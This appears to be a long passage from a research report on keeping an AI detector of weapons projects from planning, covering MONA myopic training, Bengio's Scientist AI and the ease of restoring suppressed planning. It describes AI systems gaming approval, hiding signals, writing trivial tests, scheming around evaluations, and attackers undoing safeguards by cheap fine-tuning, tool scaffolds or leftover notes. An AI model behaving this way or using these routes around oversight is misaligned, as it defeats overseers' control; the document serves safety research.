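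A system trained with MONA can still carry out very long plans, because the method only removes the reward for plans whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. This protects against a detector quietly preparing something its supervisors wouldn't recognise, but not against a supervisor who wants a weapons project planned and approves each step.

The overseer must also judge steps without seeing their results. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The summaries soon began to signal nationality through their tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and scores each step by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

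The same problem can arise if overseers approve a step because they picture a good result. A system could then earn approval for steps that lead to a result that only looks good. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan put this objection, which comes from the researcher Richard Ngo, to Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score well, but thought training was unlikely to find it because its first moves would usually look odd.

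They concluded that the risk is greatest when an overseer can predict that a step will pay off but can't see how, because an overseer who saw no benefit in the step wouldn't reward it, and one who fully understood it would object. For example, a detector might propose setting up automated contacts with suppliers, and the overseer might correctly expect more detections without noticing that the contacts will encourage the crimes.

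Lindner also conceded that the coding result may depend partly on the scoring model, which probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, trivial tests would score as high as good ones, and MONA would not discourage the model being trained from writing them.

MONA can't prevent behavior that fits inside a single step. Lindner advises developers to choose the longest step in which a system couldn't do catastrophic harm. If one step is a complete report on a company, the detector can reason for pages before writing it, and training rewards whatever reasoning led to approval, including reasoning about how to influence the reader.

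The method may also reduce performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because the commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it. People can often judge an idea they wouldn't have had themselves, so a detector trained with MONA could still become better than its supervisors at choosing what to examine.

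*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise accepts that myopic training lowers performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval. It calls MONA a notable exception among methods that developers haven't tested in frontier systems. But MONA's language-model tests had only two steps each, and Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic ones.

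The follow-up work is modest. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval scores with scores from simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat, so the experiment mainly shows that good approval is hard to replace. It leaves open whether learned approval would stay safe with enough training to make it useful.

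### A myopic detector that has read ordinary text

A myopic objective is worth using for a detector that only delivers verdicts. Each case is already a single step, so the detector loses little. Training then doesn't reward it for letting a project grow, or for wording today's report so that tomorrow's cases are easier. The developer also avoids strengthening the detector's long-horizon behaviour with delayed rewards.

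A smuggling detector trained on a short-sighted objective would mostly keep the planning ability it gained in pretraining, because nothing in the objective pushes the model to lose it. If planning helps the detector work out what a smuggler is doing, the training may even improve that ability. Someone could still give the finished detector a goal and ask it for a year's schedule of purchases.

Lindner points out that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to MONA, since it typically optimises one response at a time. Chatbots trained this way can still write long plans. In the terms used for other methods, a myopic objective affects the detector's propensity to plan but leaves most of its capability in place.

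The outcome might be different for a network trained from random weights. In Men and colleagues' crafting world, models trained only on short tasks failed at long ones. But those models lacked long plans because their training data contained none, and a myopic objective can't remove long plans from a model that has already been trained on millions of them.

Further training with a longer horizon would probably undo the benefit quickly. In the simplest case, someone raises γ from 0 to 0.9, and the detector begins to learn that waiting for a larger project brings more reward. The neural-network version of MONA is almost as easy to reverse. It collects complete runs, cuts them into single-step episodes and then applies an ordinary training update, so skipping the cutting step restores ordinary reinforcement learning. Whoever does this would also need tasks with delayed rewards, which are easy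 to build for software and harder to build for smuggling.

In an experiment that bears on how fast the change would be, Farquhar and colleagues took a Camera Dropbox agent that already always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. They didn't test the reverse, but there is little reason to expect that earlier myopic training would slow an agent's adaptation to a longer horizon any more.

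A developer could check this by giving one of two copies of a pretrained model myopic training as a detector, then training both copies on long tasks with delayed rewards. If they learned at the same speed, the myopic stage would have added no resistance to the later training. The detector might even learn faster, because it would have practiced judging single steps accurately and, with MONA, would also have learned which steps look promising to someone thinking ahead.

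## Can an AI forecast consequences without pursuing any?

A myopic objective leaves a detector able to plan but doesn't reward it for planning. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more thorough version of this strategy, in which the AI knows how people plan and what their actions lead to but has no preference about what happens.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues named the design *Scientist AI*, after an idealised scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into the actions available to a system, its intelligence, and its *goal-directedness*, a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence, including its knowledge of plans, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to answer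 questions with probabilities.

By this definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers counted one kind of case twice as heavily as another. Developers of a system that detects weapons projects might want to do this, by penalising a missed project more than a false alarm. They could avoid giving the system a preference by training it for accuracy alone and telling investigators to open a case at a probability of 5% instead of 50%.

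### From documents to probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design mathematically. Its central component is the *Predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training it, developers use software to rewrite all the source material as statements that are either true or false. The software stores measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as *communication acts*, which record only that a person or organisation said something at a particular time.

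Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the claim, but the Predictor still has to judge whether the claim is true. The detector would treat a crate's weight on a customs scale as a fact, but would treat the invoice only as evidence that the seller described the contents as vaccine equipment.

The labels are also meant to keep the Predictor from adopting other people's aims. An ordinary language model learns to continue its training text, so it may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote that text. If a smuggler writes that the inspectors must never find out, the Predictor learns that the smuggler wrote this, and it has to explain why the smuggler did so.

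The Predictor's training target is the probability

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context that comes with the question, and *D* is the fixed training dataset. The calculation starts from a prior, which gives every possible causal theory of the world some probability and favours short theories. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of theories that explain *D* well, and the target is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two equally short theories explain a company's records equally well, but only one implies that it is making a weapon. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, whereas the target is 50%. Nobody can calculate the target exactly for a large dataset, but more computation should bring the Predictor closer to it.

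A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden facts that could explain the records, such as "this company belongs to a smuggler", and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge facts that nobody has observed directly, and gives investigators a list of possible explanations to check.

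Anything that resembles agency belongs in the scaffold, the ordinary software around the Predictor. The scaffold selects the questions, filters which answers are released and carries out any actions. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault or interrupt an essential service. A detector's scaffold could contain a short, readable rule for requesting the record that should reduce uncertainty most.

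Much of this has not been built yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling software must achieve but includes no algorithm for it. Developers would also have to pay for a new pretraining run, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

### Training that ignores what the answers cause

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the Predictor with today's assistants. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, argues that training a model to please people leads it to choose answers for their effects, which results in flattery and goals that nobody intended.

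The Predictor's training should be *consequence-invariant*, which means developers may adjust the Predictor when its probability differs from the target, but never because of the effects of its answers. This is stricter than a myopic objective, which can still reward an answer for its expected effects if the reward is immediate.

The rule also applies when developers choose among saved versions of a model. Krueger and colleagues found that selection can reward foresight even when training is myopic. Developers could therefore compare versions on closed cases, but not on the cases each version confirmed after release.

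Developers may add later events to the dataset for the next training run. For a detector, most of the confirmed cases would then come from companies it had flagged. A version that overlooks small first orders would produce few records that reveal the mistake, and its successor might learn to make the same one. The developers would need to investigate a random sample of companies the detector had cleared, even though nobody had selected either version for this mistake.

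Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. Let σ be a rearrangement that swaps possible futures without changing the past or the prior probability of anything. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and the published forecast affects the chance of each move. Left and right are mirror images, so at position 0 the Predictor has to treat them alike. A Predictor steering the marker to +5 would have to favour moves to the right at 0, which would break the symmetry. A Predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

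The definition therefore protects only against preferences between futures that are interchangeable in this way. "The project is caught" and "the project escapes" have different causes and different probabilities, so they are not obviously interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse that number.

### What the 2026 paper proves

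The ideal target satisfies the definition exactly, because it depends only on the prior and the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues also prove that serious overconfidence becomes rare with enough training. For example, the Predictor would seldom assign a probability above 95% to a statement whose target probability is below 90%. The proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the target on the questions people ask it, so the conclusion adds little to the assumption.

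The main theorem concerns Predictors that haven't yet reached the target. Developers first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with safety checks in place, raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) The theorem then gives the bound

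probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R* and *C*, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups whose members have nearly the same training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If at most one in a million Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.1%.

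The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that *C* × *R* is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and for such a harm to occur it would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

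The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one mistake can cause thousands of errors in the same direction. A detector that wrongly learned that companies in free ports are never fronts would clear every smuggler who used a company there. The paper gives a related warning that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the loss.

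The case for a small *C* is that nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate either number directly. Random sampling would reveal little about the groups that matter, because they have a very low loss and a network with random weights would almost never belong to one.

The paper contains no experiments, but it suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

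The theorem also doesn't cover several risks, including deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, and interactions between several Predictors. It measures danger by the ideal target's probabilities, so it doesn't count hazards that the training data don't reveal.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A forecast can change the event it describes, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of finishing a weapon within a year if nobody publishes a forecast. The higher the published probability *q*, the more likely the group is to lose its nerve and stop, so its chance of finishing falls to 0.8 − 0.6*q*. A published forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 32%, which makes the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 50%, the solution of *q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*.

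In general, a published forecast should satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where "do" marks an action whose effects the Predictor has to take into account. Sometimes no forecast satisfies this. Say the group cancels whenever the forecast is above 50%, which reduces its chance of success to 10%, and otherwise carries on with an 80% chance. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low and every forecast above 50% is too high. The scaffold could publish the one with the smallest error, which is 50%, or publish nothing.

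In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if made. If the detector gives a small trading company a 90% chance of serving mainly smugglers next year, its bank may close its account and its honest customers may leave, until only smugglers remain. If it gives a 10% chance instead, the honest customers stay. A system free to choose between these forecasts could ruin the company while remaining accurate.

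Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between forecasts to the scaffold, which must follow a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. In 2025, they also suggested asking what would happen if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it. The detector would then report 80%, and investigators would have to remember that this figure assumes nobody saw the warning.

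A warning can also lead a group to hide its project. If the detector forecasts that inspectors will find a laboratory at a certain address, the group may move it. But a warning cannot change what the group has already bought, and the detector mainly judges what past purchases were for. Performative prediction is therefore a smaller problem for a detector than for a system that mostly forecasts the future.

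### Could a predictor of agents become one?

Commenters raised several objections to the 2025 paper under a summary posted online on behalf of Bengio and colleagues. One argued that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learned to itself, and that a powerful enough predictor would be able to find ways around most of the proposed safeguards.

The 2025 paper gives two reasons to doubt that a predictive AI would have a hidden agenda. A theory of the world that also encodes a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Working out a secret plan would also use computation that the AI needs for accurate predictions. Both reasons are weaker for a smuggling detector. It already needs a detailed model of how smugglers plan, so a hidden agenda might require only the few extra bits that point this model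 at a new goal.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden agenda would have to appear either in the Explainer's suggestions, where people could see it, or as a pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

The same commenter thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. An AI trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as people treated its top-rated move as its choice. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates plays almost exactly this way.

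Bengio and colleagues had already described agency as a matter of degree. A participant who defended the approach agreed, but stressed that this was a personal view. The participant thought training is most likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards long-term results in the world, such as a company's share price over several years, and least likely when it scores only the outputs themselves. The participant allowed for exceptions, including a model that learns by copying a powerful agent's outputs. A detector distilled from a general agent could be one of these exceptions.

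Another commenter pointed out that agency probably helps a system achieve more with the same computation. Developers who avoid agency might therefore need more computation to reach a given level of ability, and the extra computation could make agency more likely. The commenter thought experiments might be needed to find out which effect is larger.

The defender also argued that an agent selects its outputs to bring about some result, so it changes them when people change how they will respond, while a system that only tries to be accurate gives the same answer either way. Developers could test this by showing a detector the same company's records twice, saying once that investigators act on estimates of 60% or more and once that they act on estimates of 90% or more. If it answered 65% the first time and 92% the second, it would seem to be aiming for a raid. A scheming detector might recognise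 the test, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

### Turning forecasts into a plan

Even a Predictor with no aims of its own can help someone pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues raised this danger themselves in 2025. A program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, take that action, and include the result in the next question.

For a weapons project, the program could ask how likely the group is to finish undetected after each possible purchase, and choose the best:

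*a* = argmax *Q*(success | *x*, do(*a*))

It would then add this purchase to the context *x* and ask again. The same method could build a list from a detector's suspicion scores, but the plan built from these answers would probably be much better, because each answer estimates whether the project will succeed rather than how suspicious it looks.

Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and block any that are too likely to cause harm. The 2026 paper specifies a check that blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a check with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. Bengio and colleagues also say that laws and treaties would be necessary in addition to technical measures.

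Small increases can also add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 would pass this check, but together they would raise a 1% risk to about 2.7%. The developers would also need to limit the total increase.

The check assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice, which often isn't true for a detector. If the check blocked a warning because publishing it might cause a panic, the group could finish its weapon. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. A sensible fallback would be to send the blocked warning privately to a few investigators.

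Their broader reply is that agency in readable code is easier to inspect than agency in a network's weights. A person reading the planning program above would find the goal, which someone has to write down, and a loop, but not the strategy, which would come from the Predictor. The commenter who raised the earlier objections also warned that developers could build such a loop by accident once a predictor's outputs regularly lead to actions. A detector's scaffold might become one if its rule for requesting records changed from reducing uncertainty to increasing arrests.

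### Compared with removing the ability

A Predictor would suit detection better than a model that can't plan, because it would keep the ability to work out how a planner would act. Treating documents as claims also suits an investigator, since smugglers write many of their records to mislead.

It would protect against fewer dangers, however. If consequence-invariant training works, it prevents the detector from scheming for its own ends, but it would not stop a thief or a corrupt official from copying the weights, leaving out the safety checks and asking for a plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would in principle retain enough information to reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. A thief could therefore obtain an expert smuggler's plan by repeatedly asking which word would come next. Removing the ability to plan would protect against both dangers, but the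 detector would probably miss more new schemes.

The better approach therefore depends on who can access the weights. Keeping the ability and removing the aim looks better for a detector that runs on one guarded site and accepts only company records. It would be much riskier if many governments or companies ran the detector on their own computers. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside limits on access, independent checks and monitoring that the AI can't alter.

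A developer could test part of the idea without training a Predictor from scratch. The 2026 paper suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of other models. For a detector, the developer could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same company records, with the claims labelled for only one of them. The developer could then see which copy changes its verdicts when investigators change the threshold for a raid.

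The developer could also try to limit the detector's forecasting by training it only to explain past events, since its job is to judge past purchases. One version of the training objective in the 2026 paper has separate parts for explaining past events and predicting future ones. But a detector that could explain how earlier smugglers succeeded would already have most of the information it needed to predict whether a new plan would work, because the design assumes that the same causes operate in the past and the future.

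## How easily could suppressed planning be restored?

Someone could restore a detector's planning by retraining its weights or by adding software around it that does the planning. Retraining would probably cost a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on the original model. Outside software could be cheaper still, because a simple planning program needs little beyond a model that judges single steps well. No published study seems to have tried either method on a large model with suppressed planning, so the evidence comes from experiments on models with facts removed and on ordinary agents.

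### Designing and reading a relearning test

*UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, summarizes a relearning test as a ratio, the treated model's change over 50 training updates divided by the never-exposed model's change over the same updates. A ratio above 1 suggests that the treated model retained some of what the treatment was meant to remove.

The results depended heavily on the images. After the attack, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits produced fewer of the forgotten digits than the never-exposed model did. Among models trained on photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model produced more of the forgotten content than the never-exposed model did. The models' behaviour just after unlearning was not enough to predict this.

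Slow recovery can also mean that the treatment damaged the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 treated versions of Llama 3.1 8B. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text, had left general behaviour mostly intact, and the attack restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some other versions recovered very little, but only because their general abilities had collapsed. A detector with that damage would pass a relearning test even though it was useless.

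Testers also have to choose whether to report the gain in accuracy or the final accuracy. If an attack raises one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% and another's from 30% to 40%, the first has gained more, but the second ends up more accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore prefer the final accuracy on questions the retraining didn't cover, and they compare methods at points where the models had forgotten equally well. A planning test could also use tasks the retraining didn't cover, for example by retraining the model on software projects and then testing it on shipping schedules. Otherwise, the model might score well by repeating procedures it had just learned.

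A single attack is a poor test of resistance, because badly chosen settings can make any model look resistant. Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models in nine ways, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general exam score by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacked models agreed to harmful requests but had lost much of the ability to help with them.

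Every model, including five with special defences, could be made to comply with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies, the most effective attack on each one scored above 0.74. The models had learned to refuse, so the result applies most directly to a detector that has only learned to decline requests for plans. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

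Even a thorough search can miss the best attack. The most planning ability that testers recover is therefore a lower bound on what someone else could recover, and the least effort they need to recover it is an upper bound on the effort required. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own filtered models.

### What 300 million tokens cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with about 300 million. The attack therefore used

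300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.055%

as much text as the original training. The computation per token is about the same in both, so the attacker also spends about 0.055% as much on computing. If the same proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the attack would cost about $55,000.

The actual attack was much cheaper because the model was small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost little.

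The filtered models had not fully caught up after 300 million tokens, so a complete recovery would take more training, though perhaps not much more. The calculation also applies to unlearning and distillation, which try to produce a model equivalent to one never exposed to planning, because a filtered model is close to that. Even if a technique removed planning perfectly, an attacker with the weights could probably afford to teach it again from scratch if they had the right training data.

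### Why planning data is easier to get

For biological weapons, the cost of data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' data was expensive even though it was only a fairly harmless stand-in. Dangerous data would be harder to collect, since few people have the expertise and most of them would refuse to help.

An attacker can readily get the data needed to retrain a model to plan. Besides using public examples, they can ask a capable model to carry out thousands of long tasks and record what it does. Researchers have measured how well the removal of facts about viruses holds up, but the removal of planning may not hold up as well, even if a developer removed both equally thoroughly.

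One reply is that good examples of long-horizon work are scarcer than they look. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled tasks from nine open collections of computer tasks and had the same model attempt them. Its runs averaged between 4 and 16 rounds of action and response. Many artificial tasks come with materials that contain part of the solution, so the agent never has to explore or change course.

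Training on poor examples can make a model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model GLM-4.6 on 66,000 ordinary programming runs lowered its average score on six tests from 44.1% to 37.3%. Longer examples aren't always better, either. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each recorded run an agent learned from. Agents trained on short openings gave up too early, while those trained on very long stretches persisted too long with failing approaches. Agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each run solved 29 tasks on average, compared with 26 for those trained on the first 16,000.

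This scarcity of long tasks may not last. Zou and colleagues automated making them. One AI agent researches a real professional problem and builds a task from it, and a second agent, which has seen none of the preparation, tries to solve it. If the second agent can skip the hard part, the system rebuilds the task. It then extends the finished task with new requirements that depend on the earlier results. This produced 1,535 tasks, and another model's attempts at them averaged 53 rounds. Once somebody publishes such a collection, an attacker can use it without repeating the work.

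The shortage is likely to last longer for covert schemes because, although a computer can check whether a program works, it can't check whether a plan would have fooled an inspector. An attacker would have to give the model general practice at long tasks and rely on that practice carrying over to covert ones.

### How little training lengthens a model's horizon

Ordinary models can improve at long tasks with little training data. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 2,852 of their long runs. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another team had started from the same model and used 32,000 runs, but reached only 52.8%.

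The improvement spread well beyond command-line work. The share of tasks completed rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on a test of office automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on a test that combines several kinds of consumer service. Practice at long tasks in one field seems to teach skills that carry over to others, which makes it less likely that a detector's planning would stay within the subject of its retraining.

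The trained model also worked for longer. In one case study, Zou and colleagues gave both versions 12 hours to improve a method for combining three-dimensional scans. The original model stopped after 12 minutes, after rating its result good enough on a measure it had created. The trained version kept experimenting, found that its method missed surfaces visible from only some angles, and ended with a score 27% higher on a hidden test. This is one of a few selected cases, so it is more useful as an illustration of the change than as a measure of it.

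*daVinci-Agency* used even less data. Its developers looked for chains of up to five changes to the same piece of software in which each change built on or repaired an earlier one. They had GLM-4.6 work through these chains, kept the runs that closely matched what the human programmers had done, and fine-tuned the same model on 239 of them. The runs averaged 85,000 tokens, so the dataset came to about 20 million, a fifteenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The model's score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks that use many software tools, rose from 15.7% to 23.1%. When the developers used 2,786 isolated changes instead of chains, the model's average score over all six tests fell to 31.5%.

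*LIMI* (2025) reports a similar result with only 78 carefully chosen demonstrations. The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of agents, and beat models trained on up to 128 times as much data.

However, none of these models had lost its ability to plan. They had been trained on text about plans throughout pretraining, and GLM-4.6 learned from its own successes. A model that couldn't plan would have had no successes to learn from. The fine-tuning may mostly have made existing abilities more reliable. If a suppression technique only hides planning, a reasonable guess is that a few hundred or a few thousand good examples would restore it. An attacker would need more examples if the technique removes planning, and would have to take them from another model.

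The results for smaller models in *daVinci-Agency* give some support to this distinction. Training on the same 239 runs raised the average score of Qwen3-32B by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for GLM-4.6. Perhaps the weaker model had less to build on. But GLM-4.6 generated the runs, so they may have suited that model better.

### Planning supplied by outside software

Retraining the model is unnecessary if an outside program can do the planning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a program, called FLARE, in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that language models usually choose whichever next step looks best by itself, which works poorly for long plans. A traveller who follows this rule might board the fastest train towards a village, even though it doesn't stop there, and ignore a slower train that meets the village bus.

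FLARE makes a model consider what comes after each step. The model suggests a few possible actions, and the program has it predict where each would lead, by default three steps ahead. The model then compares the predicted outcomes, and the program passes the scores back to the first step of each sequence. The agent takes only the first step of the best sequence, observes the result and repeats the process. The program adds little except bookkeeping, because the model supplies the suggestions and judgements.

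Most of the tests used questions that require following a chain of links through a large network of facts. On one set of hard questions, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.9% correctly when it chose one step at a time and 58.1% with FLARE. That nearly matched the much larger GPT-4o, which answered 58.2% correctly when it chose one step at a time and 73.6% with FLARE.

Wang and colleagues also built traps, which are first steps that look attractive but lead nowhere useful. Agents that chose one step at a time fell into 55.6% of the traps, agents that kept several options open without looking at their consequences fell into 71.9%, and agents that used FLARE fell into 17.8%. After a first mistake, agents recovered 29.7% of the time with FLARE and 5.4% of the time without it.

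The method also worked in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where it raised an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 77.4%, so in that setting outside software helped about as much as changing the weights.

FLARE needs a model that can predict the outcomes of actions and rank them, and a detector needs much the same abilities to infer hidden plans. A detector that only matches orders against a list would have almost none of the abilities that a program like FLARE needs.

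These tests leave out the hardest part of strategic planning, which is predicting how other people will react. Every question in the network of facts had a valid route to the answer, and nobody was trying to block it. In a covert scheme, the model would also have to anticipate suppliers and inspectors, and its errors would compound. If it predicts each reaction correctly 90% of the time, it gets three in a row right about 73% of the time and ten in a row about 35%. FLARE limits this problem by replanning after every real step, but a detector that only writes reports needs somebody else to carry out each step.

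Outside software can also supply the other parts of long-horizon agency. It can store the goal as a line of text and keep notes in a file on what the agent has tried. It can even send difficult questions to a second model that plans well and use the detector only for its specialist knowledge. In that case, even completely removing planning from the detector's weights would make little difference.

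In experiments on factual knowledge, tools restored much of the performance that a model had lost through unlearning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made a small model unlearn the contents of certain books, which cut its score on questions about them from 37.9 to 9.7. When they gave the same model tools such as search, the score rose to 29.8. In a test on facts about public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored 68.6, higher than the original model's score without them.

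Removing the tools would make an agent much less useful, and a developer who has released a model can't control what other people connect to it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the unlearned model not to look for the forgotten material, which lowered the figure from 68.6 to 47.5. A developer could similarly train a detector to refuse requests from planning programs. But each request might look like an ordinary one to judge a single order, and someone with the weights could try to undo this training.

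Testing a model by itself can therefore be misleading. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three unlearning methods using facts about invented authors. For one model, the method that seemed to work best when the model was tested alone left it scoring 16.8% on the facts it was meant to forget. After the researchers added a memory and a search tool, that version scored 36.9%, the worst result of the three. Its score on other facts also rose, from 19.1% to 63.0%, so part of the increase came from the agent getting better at answering questions in general.

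A thorough test of a detector would combine recovery methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second safeguard to a filtered model stopped it from using dangerous facts in the prompt, but none of their defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text.

### Skills rebuilt from leftover notes

Deleting a skill from an agent can fail because traces of it remain in the agent's surroundings. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare this to uninstalling a phone app that leaves its files behind. They studied agents whose owner had withdrawn a skill, such as a small helper program or the description of a software tool. The skill's official entry was gone, but old transcripts, archives, memory records or draft files still described how it worked.

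One benchmark includes 88 test cases in which someone tries to rebuild a withdrawn skill from its leftovers. With no defence, all 88 attempts succeeded. The defence tested first searches six kinds of storage and deletes any leftovers it finds. It then labels anything derived from a withdrawn skill, tracks it through later steps, and can intervene before it becomes a permanent file or a working tool. This reduced the number of successful attempts to 10, and all 64 ordinary tasks in the benchmark still worked.

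The defence did less well on harmless tasks that closely resembled an attack. Agents passed 84.4% of these tasks without the defence, 74.2% with it, and only 18.8% with a more aggressive version. An owner who tried to block every possible route would therefore lose most of the agent's usefulness on such tasks.

Shan and colleagues designed the cases so that what remained was enough to rebuild the skills, and they simulated the dangerous final steps. The 88 successes therefore show that rebuilding is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use. The skills were also specific procedures, which are much easier to write down than a general ability to plan.

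A detector could still have a version of this problem. Suppose an agency replaces a detector that planned its own investigations with one that can't plan. The old system's case notes would record which company it examined first, what it deliberately left until later, and why. The new detector could follow those notes through a similar case without working out the order itself. If it also wrote notes after each verdict and read them before the next, it could build a long investigation from many short steps.

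### Owners, thieves and routine updates

The detector's owner is probably the most likely to restore its planning, because the owner already has the weights, the computers and years of case records. A new kind of scheme will eventually get past the detector, and the owner's staff will look for ways to improve it. They might reward it for how investigations turn out, or add a program that looks a few steps ahead. Either change could restore planning even if nobody involved wanted a dangerous system.

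The owner may also see no downside to doing this. After training on long tasks, Zou and colleagues' model improved on all 12 of their tests, including school mathematics and competition problems. The people responsible for performance would see restored planning as an improvement to the detector.

Someone who steals the weights wouldn't have the case records or the investigators' notes, but could use public examples of long tasks and rented computing power to retrain the detector to plan. However, a thief would want the detector for its knowledge of weapons, suppliers and earlier schemes, and could combine that knowledge with an open model that already plans, without retraining either one. Resistance to relearning would therefore do little to stop a capable thief, though it would still help keep the detector from planning for its own ends while its weights are secure.

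Planning could also return without anyone deciding to restore it. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious changes to a model from accidental ones, in which developers unintentionally weaken its safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Training on harmless text has undone some unlearning of facts, but it has not restored facts that were filtered out of the training data.

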